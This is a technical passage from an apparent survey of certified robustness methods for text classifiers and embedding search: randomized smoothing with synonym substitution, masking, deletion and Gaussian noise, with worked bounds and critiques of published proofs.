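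For search, the base model being smoothed can be the whole check, which encodes a copy of the query, compares it with the stored document vector and returns "accept" or "reject". The system can compare the same 1,000 copies with every document, so more documents don't require more runs of the encoder. But each document adds a chance of error. To keep the total error at 0.1 percent across 1,000 documents, α for each document has to be one in a million. A count of 750 out of 1,000 then gives a lower bound of 0.681, below the 0.688 needed in the three-word example. Doubling the sample, with the same share of votes, brings the bound back to about 0.70.

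The same addition applies to repeated attempts on one text. Someone who draws 1,000 copies, fails to get a certificate and tries again with 10,000 has had two chances to get one by luck. The error probabilities of the two attempts have to sum to at most α, for instance α/2 each.

### The cost in model calls

Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to pick the label and 100,000 to bound the share of copies that receive it, so each certificate required 100,100 runs of the base model. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time for prediction and certification the method's main weakness.

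Such large samples are often unnecessary. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, found that using a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number of samples only slightly reduces the certified distance for Gaussian noise on images. Larger samples help even less with word replacements, because no sample size can certify a shift of 0.5 or more between two labels. A unanimous vote of 100 copies certifies shifts up to 0.43, and a unanimous vote of 1,000 up to 0.49. Larger samples help mainly when the vote is close to the required share.

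For the 20-word query with two replacements, smoothing with 1,100 copies takes about a second at 1,000 texts per second. Running every variant takes only 12 seconds and certifies the original system. Smoothing becomes more attractive when more words may change. With five replacements, it still takes about a second, while running every variant takes six days. However, the larger shift makes a certificate harder to get.

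The system must also run the vote on every text it handles, even when no one asks for a certificate. Voting takes less computation than certifying because picking the top label requires fewer copies than bounding its share. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed model abstained on 12 percent of images with 100 copies, 4 percent with 1,000 and 1 percent with 10,000.

### What SAFER achieved

In 2020, Ye and colleagues tested SAFER while allowing every word to change. On 1,250 IMDB reviews, it certified 81.16 percent with a convolutional network, while the interval methods of Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues certified 79.74 and 78.74 percent with the same kind of network. These differences are small enough to be partly chance. SAFER gained more from being able to use BERT, with which it certified 87.35 percent. An ordinary BERT model classified 91 percent of unchanged reviews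 correctly, but only 20.1 percent under attack.

Amazon product reviews, which have five possible ratings instead of two labels, were much harder to certify. SAFER certified 24.92 percent of 6,500 reviews, and the interval methods certified 14.00 and 12.36 percent.

The IMDB figures also depend heavily on the synonym table. Ye and colleagues counted two words as synonyms if their vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Jia and colleagues reported 74.2 percent with their own table, several points less than Ye and colleagues measured for the same method. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* tested SAFER with Jia and colleagues' table and found that SAFER certified only about 69 percent.

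To cover words outside the table, Ye and colleagues suggest adding a placeholder for unknown words to every synonym set, but they call this a naive solution.

### WordDP and differential privacy

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, derived a similar guarantee from differential privacy, a property of randomized calculations on databases. A calculation has this property if changing one record never changes the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε, which limits how much the result can reveal about that record. Their method, WordDP, treats the sentence as the database and its words as the records.

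If substitutions can change each label's average score by at most a factor of e^ε, they cannot change the top label when its score is more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's. With two labels whose scores add up to 1, certification requires a top score above 0.73 at ε = 0.5 and above 0.95 at ε = 1.5. This fits the IMDB experiments, where almost no text could be certified once ε reached about 1.5.

WordDP makes the copies by sampling from texts that differ from the input in at most L words, with higher probability for texts whose scores from the base model are similar to the input's. Computing the exact probabilities would require running the model on every candidate, so Wang and colleagues instead draw candidates uniformly and take a weighted average of their scores.

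In a test of a small recurrent network against a synonym attack, up to 97.2 percent of attacked IMDB reviews whose originals had been certified got the right label, compared with 72.7 percent for SAFER. On AG-News, the figures were 71.9 and 64.7 percent. If a certificate is valid and the original label is right, no attack within the declared set can succeed. A possible explanation for the errors is that the attack took its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and many of them were missing from the defenders' tables.

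WordDP took 6.25 seconds per IMDB review, while SAFER took 230.35 seconds. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the time SAFER spends comparing synonym sets. But the overlaps between these sets depend only on the words, not the text, so a program could compute them once for the whole vocabulary and then look them up.

The proof has a more serious problem. The privacy property requires both texts to draw from the same candidates, but WordDP centres the candidates on whatever text it receives. Suppose L is 1 and two words can change. No candidate generated from the original has both words replaced, but if the first word has already been replaced in the input, changing the second produces such a candidate. Its probability rises from zero to a positive value, and no finite factor can bound that increase. The proof works for candidates centred on the original, but the system doesn't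 have the original when it receives an altered text.

### Filtering the copies by meaning

*CluCERT*, the AAAI 2026 smoothing method for large language models, tries to remove bad copies before the vote. A language model first reduces the text to its most important words. To make each of 1,000 copies, the method keeps some of these words at random and replaces the others with synonyms. It then computes an embedding for each copy, groups the embeddings into clusters, and takes the vote using only the copies in the largest cluster.

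The method is meant to keep a copy with a badly chosen synonym from influencing the result. The experiments used 2,000 texts per dataset and ChatGPT-3.5, already an old model by then. They set α = 0.05, which allows fifty times as many false certificates as α = 0.001. The table shows the average number of word changes for which the method issued a certificate. GSM8K is a set of math word problems.

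| Method | SST-2 | AG-News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Masking, with a language model filling the gaps | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clusters | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

The clusters added only 0.07 to 0.13 words. CluCERT was about 6.8 times as fast as the method in the second row, mainly because it takes synonyms from a dictionary and embeddings instead of generating them with a language model.

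#### Does the guarantee survive the filter?

The smoothing argument holds only if a copy shared by two texts counts the same way for both. CluCERT's filter can violate this condition because the largest cluster depends on the other copies, which depend on the input. The filter may keep a copy when it comes from the original text and discard the same copy when it comes from the altered text.

Suppose a classifier labels 600 of 1,000 copies "positive" and 400 "negative", and a substitution can shift these shares by up to 0.1. Without a filter, the lower bound on the positive share at α = 0.05 is 0.574. Subtracting the shift leaves 0.474, which is below one half, so the method abstains. Now suppose a filter keeps only the largest cluster, which contains all 600 positive copies and 100 negative ones. The positive share rises to 600 out of 700 and the lower bound to about 0.83, so the method certifies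 the label. The substitution might leave 510 positive and 490 negative copies, which is within the permitted shift. If the largest cluster then contains all 490 negative copies and 100 positive ones, the label changes to "negative" and the certificate was false.

Researchers had already found this kind of error in image certification, where some methods adjust the noise to each image. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, showed that such methods lacked a formal guarantee, so their certificates were unjustified. They could restore the guarantee only under strict limits on how the noise varies. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises the same concern about more recent methods. SAFER's random copies also depend on the input, but its bound accounts for this through the overlaps,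 whereas CluCERT's bound has no term for a change in the filter.

Its theorem about clusters doesn't show that the larger certificates are true either. The theorem states that if filtering raises the top label's vote share and lowers all others, the certified number of changes grows. This would explain why the numbers improve.

Other steps have similar gaps:

- **Shortening the text.** The certificate counts changes to the shortened text. One substitution in the full text could lead the language model to keep different words, and the shortened versions might then differ in many places.
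- **Filling the gaps.** The proof assumes that two texts give identical copies whenever the method has hidden all the words in which they differ. This fails if the method fills each gap with synonyms of the hidden word, as its description suggests, because "found" and "discovered" can have different synonyms.
- **Estimating the shift.** The bound multiplies the probability that a changed word stays visible by a factor γ, defined for the worst case. In practice, *CluCERT* uses the top label's vote share instead, on the assumption that the visibility of the changed word doesn't affect the vote. An attacker would choose precisely the words for which it does.

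The last gap alone can determine whether a text gets a certificate. Suppose a text has 20 words, each copy keeps five of them, and one word may change. That word stays visible in a quarter of the copies. If the top label has 70 percent of the vote, the approximation puts the largest loss at 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175, which leaves 52.5 percent, enough for a certificate. But if the word is decisive and 95 percent of the copies that show it vote for the label, the loss can reach 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.2375, which leaves 46.25 percent, not enough for a certificate.

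CluCERT's certified numbers are therefore better read as estimates of robustness than as guarantees. The method still seems to help against actual attacks. On SST-2, with the open model Vicuna, the TextBugger attack succeeded on 41.3 percent of texts under CluCERT and 52.3 percent under random masking. CluCERT also had higher accuracy on unchanged texts.

A filter can be sound if its decision on each copy depends only on that copy's text, for example if it rejects ungrammatical sentences. The filter is then part of the base model, with "discard" as an additional label. The vote shares must still be calculated over all the copies, not only those that remain. In the example with 600 positive votes, 100 negative votes and 300 discarded copies, the gap between the positive and negative shares is 0.5. This is more than twice the shift of 0.1, with ample room for sampling error, so such a filter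 could turn an abstention into a valid certificate.

Seferis and colleagues smooth models that produce whole sentences from an image and a prompt, and use a second language model to decide which of the answers mean the same. They still count every copy, and the second model's error rate enters the bound. If that model misjudges equivalent and different answers at the same rate ε, a lower bound of q on the observed share becomes (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) for the true share. With q = 0.705 and ε = 0.05, this gives 0.728. The correction is upward only because the model is assumed to err at the same rate in both directions. If it only erred by accepting 5 percent of the different answers as equivalent, the true share could be as low as 0.689.

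## Smoothing without a synonym table: masking, deletion and embedding noise

A smoothing method that hides words instead of replacing them doesn't need a synonym table like SAFER's. Once a changed word is hidden, the copy is the same whether the substitute was a synonym, a misspelling or an unrelated word.

### Why hiding words covers any replacement

Suppose the method makes each copy of an n-word text by leaving k randomly chosen words visible and putting a neutral mask symbol in place of the others. Someone then changes r words. If the masks cover all r of them, the copy is identical to one from the original text, so the base model gives both the same label. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to pick k words out of n, C(n − r, k) of these choices avoid every changed word. The chance that at least one changed word stays visible is therefore

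Δ = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

Δ takes the place of SAFER's shift, so with two labels the top one needs a share above 0.5 + Δ.

For the 20-word query with two replacements and two visible words, 153 of the 190 possible copies hide both changed words. Δ is 37/190, or 0.195, and "accept" needs more than 69.5 percent of the vote. Showing more words makes the copies easier to judge but raises the requirement:

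| Visible words | Possible copies | Chance of seeing a changed word | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.100 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 190 | 0.195 | 69.5% |
| 3 | 1,140 | 0.284 | 78.4% |
| 4 | 4,845 | 0.368 | 86.8% |
| 5 | 15,504 | 0.447 | 94.7% |
| 6 | 38,760 | 0.521 | Impossible |

With two visible words, the system can run the base model on all 190 copies and count the votes exactly instead of sampling, so the certificate is deterministic. If "accept" gets at least 133 votes, no two replacements can overturn it. The check takes a fifth of a second at 1,000 texts per second and covers all of the roughly 475 billion variants with two changed words. However, the certificate applies to a system that classifies the query two words at a time, and whose verdict must stay the same even when the replacements change the query's meaning.

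In long texts, Δ is close to 1 − mʳ, where m is the share of words masked and r is the number of words changed. The number of changed words a method can certify therefore depends mainly on m rather than the length of the text. With 90 percent of the words masked, a method can certify at most about six changed words, even if the vote is unanimous.

### RanMASK

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe RanMASK, their version of this method, in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, on masked texts and tested it on 1,000 news articles from AG News and 1,000 film-review sentences from SST-2. Each certificate used 5,000 copies and α = 0.05. They report certifying over half of the AG News texts against any change of five words, and over half of the SST-2 texts against any change of two. Misclassified texts count as failures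 in the table's medians.

| Share masked | AG News accuracy | AG News median | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 word | 91.2% | 1 word |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 words | 84.3% | 1 word |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 words | 81.4% | 2 words |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 words | 49.6% | None |

These medians appear to be one too high. If the method masks only 40 percent of the words, a changed word is visible in about 60 percent of the copies, so even a unanimous vote can't certify a single change. The error probably comes from the published procedure, which first tests zero changes and adds one to its count after every success, so a text that passes only the first test gets a count of 1. *CERT-ED* repeated the AG News experiment with its own training and found medians of two words at 80 percent masking and four at 90 percent, both one less than RanMASK's. The corrected results would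 be four words for AG News and one for SST-2.

#### The factor β

RanMASK also uses a smaller shift than Δ. Its theorem multiplies Δ by β, the label's vote share among the copies that show at least one changed word, because an attacker can only take away votes that the label has. This is correct if β is the value for the positions that the attacker changes. These positions are unknown, so RanMASK uses the label's overall vote share as β, the same shortcut as in *CluCERT*.

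To justify this, Zeng and colleagues drew 200 random sets of positions per text, averaged β over them and found the average almost equal to the vote share. The two had to agree, because every copy shows the same number of words and so shows a changed word for the same fraction of the possible position sets. This makes the average of β over all sets exactly equal to the vote share for any model. An attacker would choose the positions with the highest β, and the average does not show how high β is there.

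A certificate can fail for the 20-word query. Suppose 124 of the 190 copies (65.3 percent) vote "accept". RanMASK would estimate the largest loss at 0.195 × 65.3, or 12.7 points, which leaves 52.6 percent. With 5,000 sampled copies, that is enough for a certificate. But if two words are decisive, all 37 copies that show at least one of them may vote "accept". Replacing both words could then remove all 37 votes and leave 87 out of 190, or 45.8 percent, so the decision would change.

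Setting β to 1 is safe because an attacker can't remove more votes than there are copies showing a changed word. For a 38-word news article with four words visible and four changed, this raises the required vote share from about 80 to 87 percent. The same correction would close this gap in *CluCERT*.

For short texts, a program can improve on β = 1 without running the model again. After collecting all 190 votes, it counts, for each of the 190 pairs of positions, the "accept" votes among the 153 copies that hide both words. If every pair has at least 96 such votes, the decision is safe. If the copies are sampled, each pair needs its own confidence bound, at α/190.

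#### Attacks on a vote

RanMASK did well against attacks, but Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in the preprint of the RanMASK paper, found that voting over masked copies of a text can make a model look more robust than it is. TextFooler, a common synonym attack, searches for word changes that lower the model's confidence. If the model gives nearly every copy the same label, changing one word hardly affects the vote, so TextFooler can't identify promising changes.

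One test on AG News replaced the vote with an average of the base model's raw scores, which gives the attack more information. Accuracy under TextFooler then fell from 68.6 to 13.2 percent for RanMASK with 5 percent of words masked, and from 78.6 to 26.1 percent for SAFER. With 90 percent masking, RanMASK's accuracy fell only from 51.9 to 47.3 percent. Masking 5 percent of the words can't certify anything, so the 68.6 percent mainly reflects an attack weakened by the vote.

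For SST-2, Zeng and colleagues also tried masking words to which a language model assigns low probability, since attackers often introduce such words. This raised accuracy under TextFooler from 12.9 to 23.4 percent. The formula for Δ doesn't apply to this version, because changing a word can also change which other words the method masks.

### Random deletion and edit distance

Masking can't certify against inserted words, because an insertion changes the length of the text and every masked copy preserves that length. Random deletion avoids this by removing each word independently with probability p and leaving no mark in its place. If someone replaces r words, all r are deleted with probability pʳ, and the remaining text could equally have come from the original. The vote shares can therefore shift by at most 1 − pʳ, which is 0.19 for two replacements at p = 0.9.

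If someone adds a word, the method deletes it with probability p, leaving a copy of the original. If someone removes a word, the argument runs in reverse, because deleting that word from the original leaves a copy of the shorter text. The theorem in *CERT-ED* covers all of these cases, including mixtures. It gives the lead that the top label needs over the runner-up:

| Change to r words | Lead must exceed | For p = 0.9 and r = 2 |
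|---|---|---|
| Removed | 1 − pʳ | 0.19 |
| Added | (1 − pʳ) / pʳ | 0.235 |
| Replaced | 2(1 − pʳ) | 0.38 |

Replacements require the largest lead, so a bound that covers r replacements also covers any r edits. The bound can be stricter than necessary for other changes. For example, moving one word counts as two edits, but the copies match as long as that word is deleted from both, so the theorem requires a lead of just over 0.2 rather than 0.38.

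RS-Del, the 2023 paper that introduced this method, proved the guarantee for two labels and applied it to malware detection. *CERT-ED* extended it to any number of labels by also bounding how much the runner-up label's probability can rise. It tested the method with RoBERTa on five text datasets covering news topics, film reviews, spam, unreliable news (LUN) and satirical news (SatNews). Each certificate used 4,000 copies at 95 percent confidence. The table compares deletion with RanMASK at the same rate.

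| Dataset | Average words | Rate | Ordinary accuracy | Deletion: accuracy, median edits | Masking: accuracy, median words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3%, 2 | 93.9%, 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2 | 86.9%, 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8%, 6 | 97.7%, 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3%, 6 | 97.9%, 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1%, 8 | 90.1%, 7 |

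At a deletion rate of 90 percent, the method can certify at most six edits, since 0.9⁷ is below one half. More than half of the spam and LUN texts therefore got the largest possible certificate. The medians for the two methods are similar, but a certificate for six edits covers more altered texts than one for six replacements, because edits also include insertions and deletions. For SpamAssassin, it covers at least 15 times as many.

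Deletion works less well for short texts. At a rate of 90 percent, about 12 percent of the copies of a 20-word query contain no words, whereas masking always leaves two words. At 99 percent, about two-thirds of the copies of a typical AG News article are empty, and accuracy drops to 25 percent, which is no better than guessing among four topics. The spam filter still classifies 84 percent of messages correctly at this rate, and its median certificate covers 25 edits.

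Against actual attacks that insert words, deletion isn't always better than masking. On AG News, accuracy under the Clare attack was 67.9 percent with deletion and 77.3 percent with masking. But *CERT-ED* limited each attack to ten minutes, and deletion runs faster, so the attack made an average of 8,891 queries against deletion and 4,253 against masking.

### Matching the deletion rate to the length

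A fixed rate of 90 percent leaves about two words of a 20-word query but 46 of a 460-word review. The review could probably lose more. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore raise the deletion rate with the length n of the text:

rate = the larger of p_min and 1 − m/n

Here p_min is the minimum rate, and m is roughly the number of words to keep. For IMDB, with p_min at 90 percent and m at 23, a 460-word review gets a rate of 95 percent. This raises the highest possible certificate from 6 replacements to 13. A 20-word text still gets the minimum rate, so the method does not help with the query.

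Noise that depends on the input can invalidate a certificate, as Súkeník and colleagues showed for images. In *AdaptDel*, adding a word lengthens the text and changes the deletion rate, so the same copy can be more likely under one text than the other. The proof accounts for this with the ratio of the two probabilities, which depends only on how many words the copy keeps. It assumes the worst case, in which the top label's votes come from the copies that lose the most probability, and computes the vote share that would remain. It computes an upper bound on the runner-up's share in a similar way.

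The rate depends only on length, so the program has to check each combination of removed, added and replaced words rather than every possible text. This step takes less than 5 percent of the total time.

A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses the training data to choose how many words to keep for each group. The table shows the average number of certified edits, with accuracy on unchanged texts in parentheses. The fixed rate and the minimum rate for AdaptDel are both 90 percent.

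| Dataset | Fixed rate | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five ratings | 0.75 (58.6%) | 0.99 (57.0%) | 0.77 (56.2%) |
| IMDB | 2.35 (88.3%) | 2.86 (88.0%) | 2.77 (88.1%) |
| SpamAssassin | 5.03 (97.8%) | 6.25 (97.7%) | 12.35 (96.9%) |
| LUN | 4.94 (98.2%) | 5.65 (97.9%) | 10.69 (95.1%) |

Huang and colleagues report that their methods increase the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Most of this increase seems to come from deleting more words, which is also possible at a fixed rate. On SpamAssassin, the median certificate covers about 10³⁹ texts at a fixed deletion rate of 90 percent and 10⁷³ with AdaptDel+. *CERT-ED* had already reached 10⁶⁷ with a fixed rate of 95 percent, at slightly higher accuracy than AdaptDel+. Adapting the rate adds about six orders of magnitude to that. On IMDB, AdaptDel with a minimum rate of 95 percent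 does no better on this measure than a fixed rate of 95 percent.

### Noise on word vectors

Text-CRS, Zhang and colleagues' framework, certifies robustness to four kinds of text change, using a different type of noise for each. It represents a text as a list of word vectors and a record of their positions, and can randomly alter both.

| Change | Noise | What the certified radius limits |
|---|---|---|
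| Synonyms | Random synonyms, with close ones more likely | The sum of the substitutes' ranks |
| Reordering | Shuffling within groups of positions | The total number of places the words move |
| Insertion | Gaussian noise on the vectors, and shuffling | The distance between the vectors, and the places moved |
| Deletion | Setting random vectors to zero, and shuffling | The number of vectors set to zero, and the places moved |

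The synonym radius is the easiest to interpret. A word's closest synonym has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. If the top two labels have vote shares p₁ and p₂, and ε controls how quickly the probabilities fall with rank, the radius is the larger of

ln(p₁/p₂) / (2ε) and −ln(1 − p₁ + p₂) / ε.

For shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this gives 32. Two replacements from lists of eight have ranks that total at most 16, so the certificate would cover the declared changes to the query. The theorem assumes that ranks add up, so that moving one step from "good" and then two more is the same as moving three. Ordinary lists of nearest neighbours don't guarantee this, because a neighbour of "good" such as "excellent" has its own neighbours in a different order, so anyone who uses the bound should check that the synonym lists fit the assumption.

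For reordering, the radius is the group size times the lead of the top label, so a group of 20 words and a lead of 0.8 give a radius of 16. Swapping two neighbouring words moves them a total of 2 places. Moving the last word of the query to the front gives a total of 38, because that word moves 19 places and each of the other 19 moves one. This change can't be certified even when the vote is unanimous, because the radius is then only 20.

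Inserting or deleting a word also moves the words after it. *CERT-ED* shows that if a text fills all n positions of the model's input, removing the first word requires a radius of 2(n − 1), but the radius never exceeds n. It concludes that these certificates cover no arbitrary insertion or deletion in texts of more than two words. This is too pessimistic for texts much shorter than the model's input. If the model pads a 20-word query to 256 positions, removing the first word requires a radius of only 38, and the radius can be as high as 256. At that radius, however, the noise shuffles all the positions, so the model can't tell a flight from Paris to London from one in the opposite direction.

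The Gaussian part of the insertion certificate has the same form as for images. For noise with standard deviation σ, its radius is

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.28σ. This is a distance between vectors, not a number of words. It covers an inserted word only if that word's vector is close enough to the vector it displaces, which may be a blank. *CERT-ED* notes that the published radii are smaller than the largest distance between two words, so they don't cover every possible insertion. Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7 percent across five attacks, but this doesn't mean that 81.7 percent of texts are safe from an arbitrary added or removed word.

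### Changes to a text and an image together

Some models read a text and an image together, and an attacker may change both. Masking and Gaussian noise can be combined for such a model if the method draws them independently. First, subtract Δ from the top label's vote share p to allow for copies that show a changed word. In the remaining copies the texts are identical, so only the image differs, and the Gaussian bound applies. If the image moves by a distance d, the label keeps a vote share of at least

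Φ(Φ⁻¹(p − Δ) − d/σ).

Suppose the text is the 20-word query with two visible words, and the label has 90 percent of the vote. If only the image changes, the label is safe as long as the image moves less than 1.28σ. If two words may change as well, the limit falls to 0.54σ. Separate certificates for the text and the image don't cover changes to both, because each holds only if the other input stays the same.

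### What hiding most of the text costs

Like SAFER, the masking and deletion methods above all train the base model on texts altered in the same way. BERT and RoBERTa are well suited to masking because they were pretrained to predict masked words. AdaptDel+'s final deletion rates aren't available during training, so it trains with random rates between 70 and 99 percent.

Fine-tuning can't restore information missing from the copies. In SST-2, the sentiment of a sentence may depend on a single word, such as "love". Once the method masks more than half of the words, most copies lack that word. At 90 percent masking, Zeng and colleagues couldn't train a usable SST-2 model. Spam has many telltale words, so the filter's accuracy hardly changed. Yelp ratings are harder to predict because neighbouring ratings differ only slightly, and accuracy fell from 69 percent to between 56 and 59 percent.

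Denoising uses a language model to fill in the masked words, so the classifier receives complete sentences and may need no fine-tuning. The guarantee still holds if the language model receives only the masked copy, because it then counts as part of the base model. The gain over plain masking in *CluCERT* was only about a tenth, and denoising requires running a language model for every copy. The benefit is doubtful for search queries, since no model can reliably recover a flight's destination when only "cheap" and "from" are left unmasked.

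Deletion is faster than masking because it shortens the copies. With 5,000 copies per text, certifying an IMDB review on an A100 graphics processor took 13.3 seconds with masking, 3.3 seconds with deletion at a fixed rate and 1.8 seconds with AdaptDel+. Even 1.8 seconds is slow for a system that handles many texts.

A small proxy model could predict the certified number of changes from a single run. To calibrate it, a developer would run the full procedure on a separate set of texts and lower the predictions until at most 5 percent were too high. This would avoid nearly all of the 5,000 runs for each new text, but it would give a weaker guarantee. The error rate would stay near 5 percent only on average, and only for texts like those in the calibration set. The prediction for a particular text could be wrong every time, and an attacker could look for such texts. With full smoothing, the error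 probability α applies to each text separately. It is safer to use the proxy to pick out texts likely to earn a certificate, then run the full procedure on those texts before any later step relies on the result.

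## Turning a label guarantee into a bound on the embedding

Most text certificates, including the kind Bouri and colleagues aim for, guarantee only that the predicted label won't change, while a similarity search needs a bound on how far the embedding moves.

The masking argument behind *CluCERT* can also bound the embedding, because little of it depends on labels. When the masks hide every changed word, the masked copies of the two texts are identical, so any function, whether an encoder or a classifier, gives the same result for both. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) makes the general point that smoothing certifies the average of any bounded function.

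### Averaging the embeddings of masked copies

Suppose the base encoder gives every text an embedding of length 1. The smoothed encoder embeds each masked copy and averages the results. The following bound on its drift is a derivation from the masking argument, not a theorem from the masking papers:

1. Pair each copy of the original with the copy of the altered text that shows the same positions.
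2. If the copy hides all the changed words, the two embeddings are identical.
3. If it shows a changed word, the two embeddings are at most 2 apart, because both have length 1.
4. The share of copies that show a changed word is Δ, so the two averages are at most 2Δ apart.

When each copy shows two words and two of the query's words are replaced, 37 of the 190 copies show at least one replacement. The drift bound is therefore 2 × 37/190, or 0.39, far above the query's margin of 0.09. Showing only one word per copy lowers the bound to 0.20, which is still above the margin.

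The factor of 2 covers the extreme case in which a replacement reverses the direction of a copy's embedding. Some encoders rule this out. If the last layer is a ReLU, no coordinate is negative, so two embeddings are at most √2 apart and the bound falls to 0.28. More generally, if the cosine similarity of two embeddings is provably at least c, they are at most √(2 − 2c) apart. A high c tightens the bound but also pushes the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents closer together. In a comparison of retrieval models, *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) found that a high average similarity between random documents was the clearest sign of vulnerability to changes in wording.

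With a synonym table, a program can measure how far the copies' embeddings move instead of assuming the worst case. If each word has eight substitutes, the two-word copies have only 190 × 9² = 15,390 possible combinations, even if every word in the query changes. Encoding them all takes about 15 seconds at 1,000 texts per second. If no permitted change moves any copy's embedding by more than 0.4, the drift bound for two replacements falls to 0.195 × 0.4 = 0.078. This is no faster than running all 12,321 variants of the query through the base encoder. But the same 15,390 embeddings also give a bound of 0.18 for five replacements, where running every variant would take about six days.

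The general bound of 0.39, like other masking guarantees, also covers replacements that change the meaning. Koomullil argues that an embedding should move little under harmless edits and a lot under significant ones, such as a negation or a different name. He measures this with the "selective gap", the smallest squared movement under the significant edits minus the largest under the harmless ones. A masking bound limits both kinds of movement, so hiding more words to lower the bound also makes the encoder worse at distinguishing different queries.

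### Scaling the average back to length 1

An average of unit vectors is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way. Its squared length equals the average cosine similarity between two independently drawn vectors, so an average similarity of 0.36 gives a length of 0.6. Many search systems are built for vectors of length 1, and scaling a shorter average up to that length also scales up its drift.

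If the average has length s and moves by at most δ, its direction turns by at most arcsin(δ/s). The distance between the rescaled vectors is then at most 2 sin(½ arcsin(δ/s)). For δ = 0.39, this gives:

| Length of the average | Drift bound after rescaling |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 1.24 |
| Below 0.39 | None |

Two-word fragments of a query can have very different embeddings, so their average can be short. The system can avoid the problem by using the average without normalizing it. Its dot product with any stored unit vector still changes by at most 0.39. But if the average has length 0.6, no document can score above 0.6, so the old threshold of 0.75 would reject every document.

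### Sampling error in a vector

The query has few enough copies to encode them all. For longer texts, the system has to estimate the average from a sample. By McDiarmid's inequality, the average of N independently drawn unit vectors lies within

(1 + √(2 ln(1/α))) / √N

of the true average, except with probability at most α. The number of coordinates doesn't matter. At α = 0.001, the error is at most 0.149 for 1,000 copies, 0.047 for 10,000 and 0.015 for 100,000. It counts twice, because the system also has to sample when it encodes the altered text. Even with 10,000 copies each time, the two errors could add up to 0.094, which is more than the query's whole margin.

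Fixing the masks in advance removes this error. For example, the system could always divide a 20-word query into the same ten pairs of words and show one pair in each copy. The encoder would then run ten times instead of 190. Two replacements affect at most two of the ten copies, so the drift bound is 0.40, almost the same as before. The bound is deterministic and holds even if an attacker knows the pairs.

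### Gaussian noise on continuous inputs

*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) averages embeddings in the same way but adds Gaussian noise to images. Its classifier has only a few examples of each class. It averages their embeddings into a prototype for the class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest prototype.

If every base embedding has length 1, averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ provably gives an embedding with Lipschitz constant √(2/(πσ²)). Changing an image by a distance d therefore moves its averaged embedding by at most about 0.80d/σ. This result is closely related to the masking bound. When two Gaussian noise distributions have centres d apart, the share that does not overlap is erf(d/(2√2σ)), where erf is the error function. Twice that share also bounds how far the embedding moves, and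 for small d it is almost exactly 0.80d/σ.

To certify a label, Pautov and colleagues divide the embedding's distance from the nearest class boundary by the Lipschitz constant. Their printed formula for that distance contains an error. For the two nearest prototypes c₁ and c₂ and the smoothed embedding g, their derivation leads to

(‖c₂ − g‖² − ‖c₁ − g‖²) / (2‖c₂ − c₁‖),

but the theorem and the algorithm square the norm in the denominator. If the prototypes are 0.5 apart, the printed version doubles the distance and could certify an image that isn't safe.

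Averaging measured distances would overestimate how far an embedding is from a prototype, because sampling noise makes the estimated embedding lie too far away on average. Their method avoids this bias by computing two independent estimates of the embedding, subtracting the prototype from each and taking the dot product, whose expected value is exactly the true squared distance. In tests on three image collections, the method failed to find a clearly nearest prototype for 1.2 to 3.8 percent of images. Certification took 0.04 seconds per image with 1,000 samples and 4.7 seconds with 100,000.

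### Center smoothing

An average can shift when only a few copies produce unusual outputs. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, use the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs, which outliers affect much less. Their method works for any output with a suitable distance, including angles between embeddings. It has four steps:

1. Run the base model on noisy copies of the input, and choose the output with the smallest median distance to the others. This approximates the centre.
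2. Draw fresh copies to check that the ball around this output contains close to half of all outputs. If the check fails, abstain.
3. For a permitted change of size d, compute p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.55) + d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 0.55 is one half plus an allowance for sampling error.
4. Draw more copies and find a radius around the centre that contains slightly more than a share p of the outputs. The certified drift is three times this radius.

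If d equals σ, p is 0.87, so a ball that contains 87 percent of the original input's outputs is guaranteed to contain more than half of the altered input's outputs. The altered input's own ball also contains about half of them, so the two balls must overlap, which limits the distance between their centres. The factor is 3 rather than 2 because step 1 only approximates the centres.

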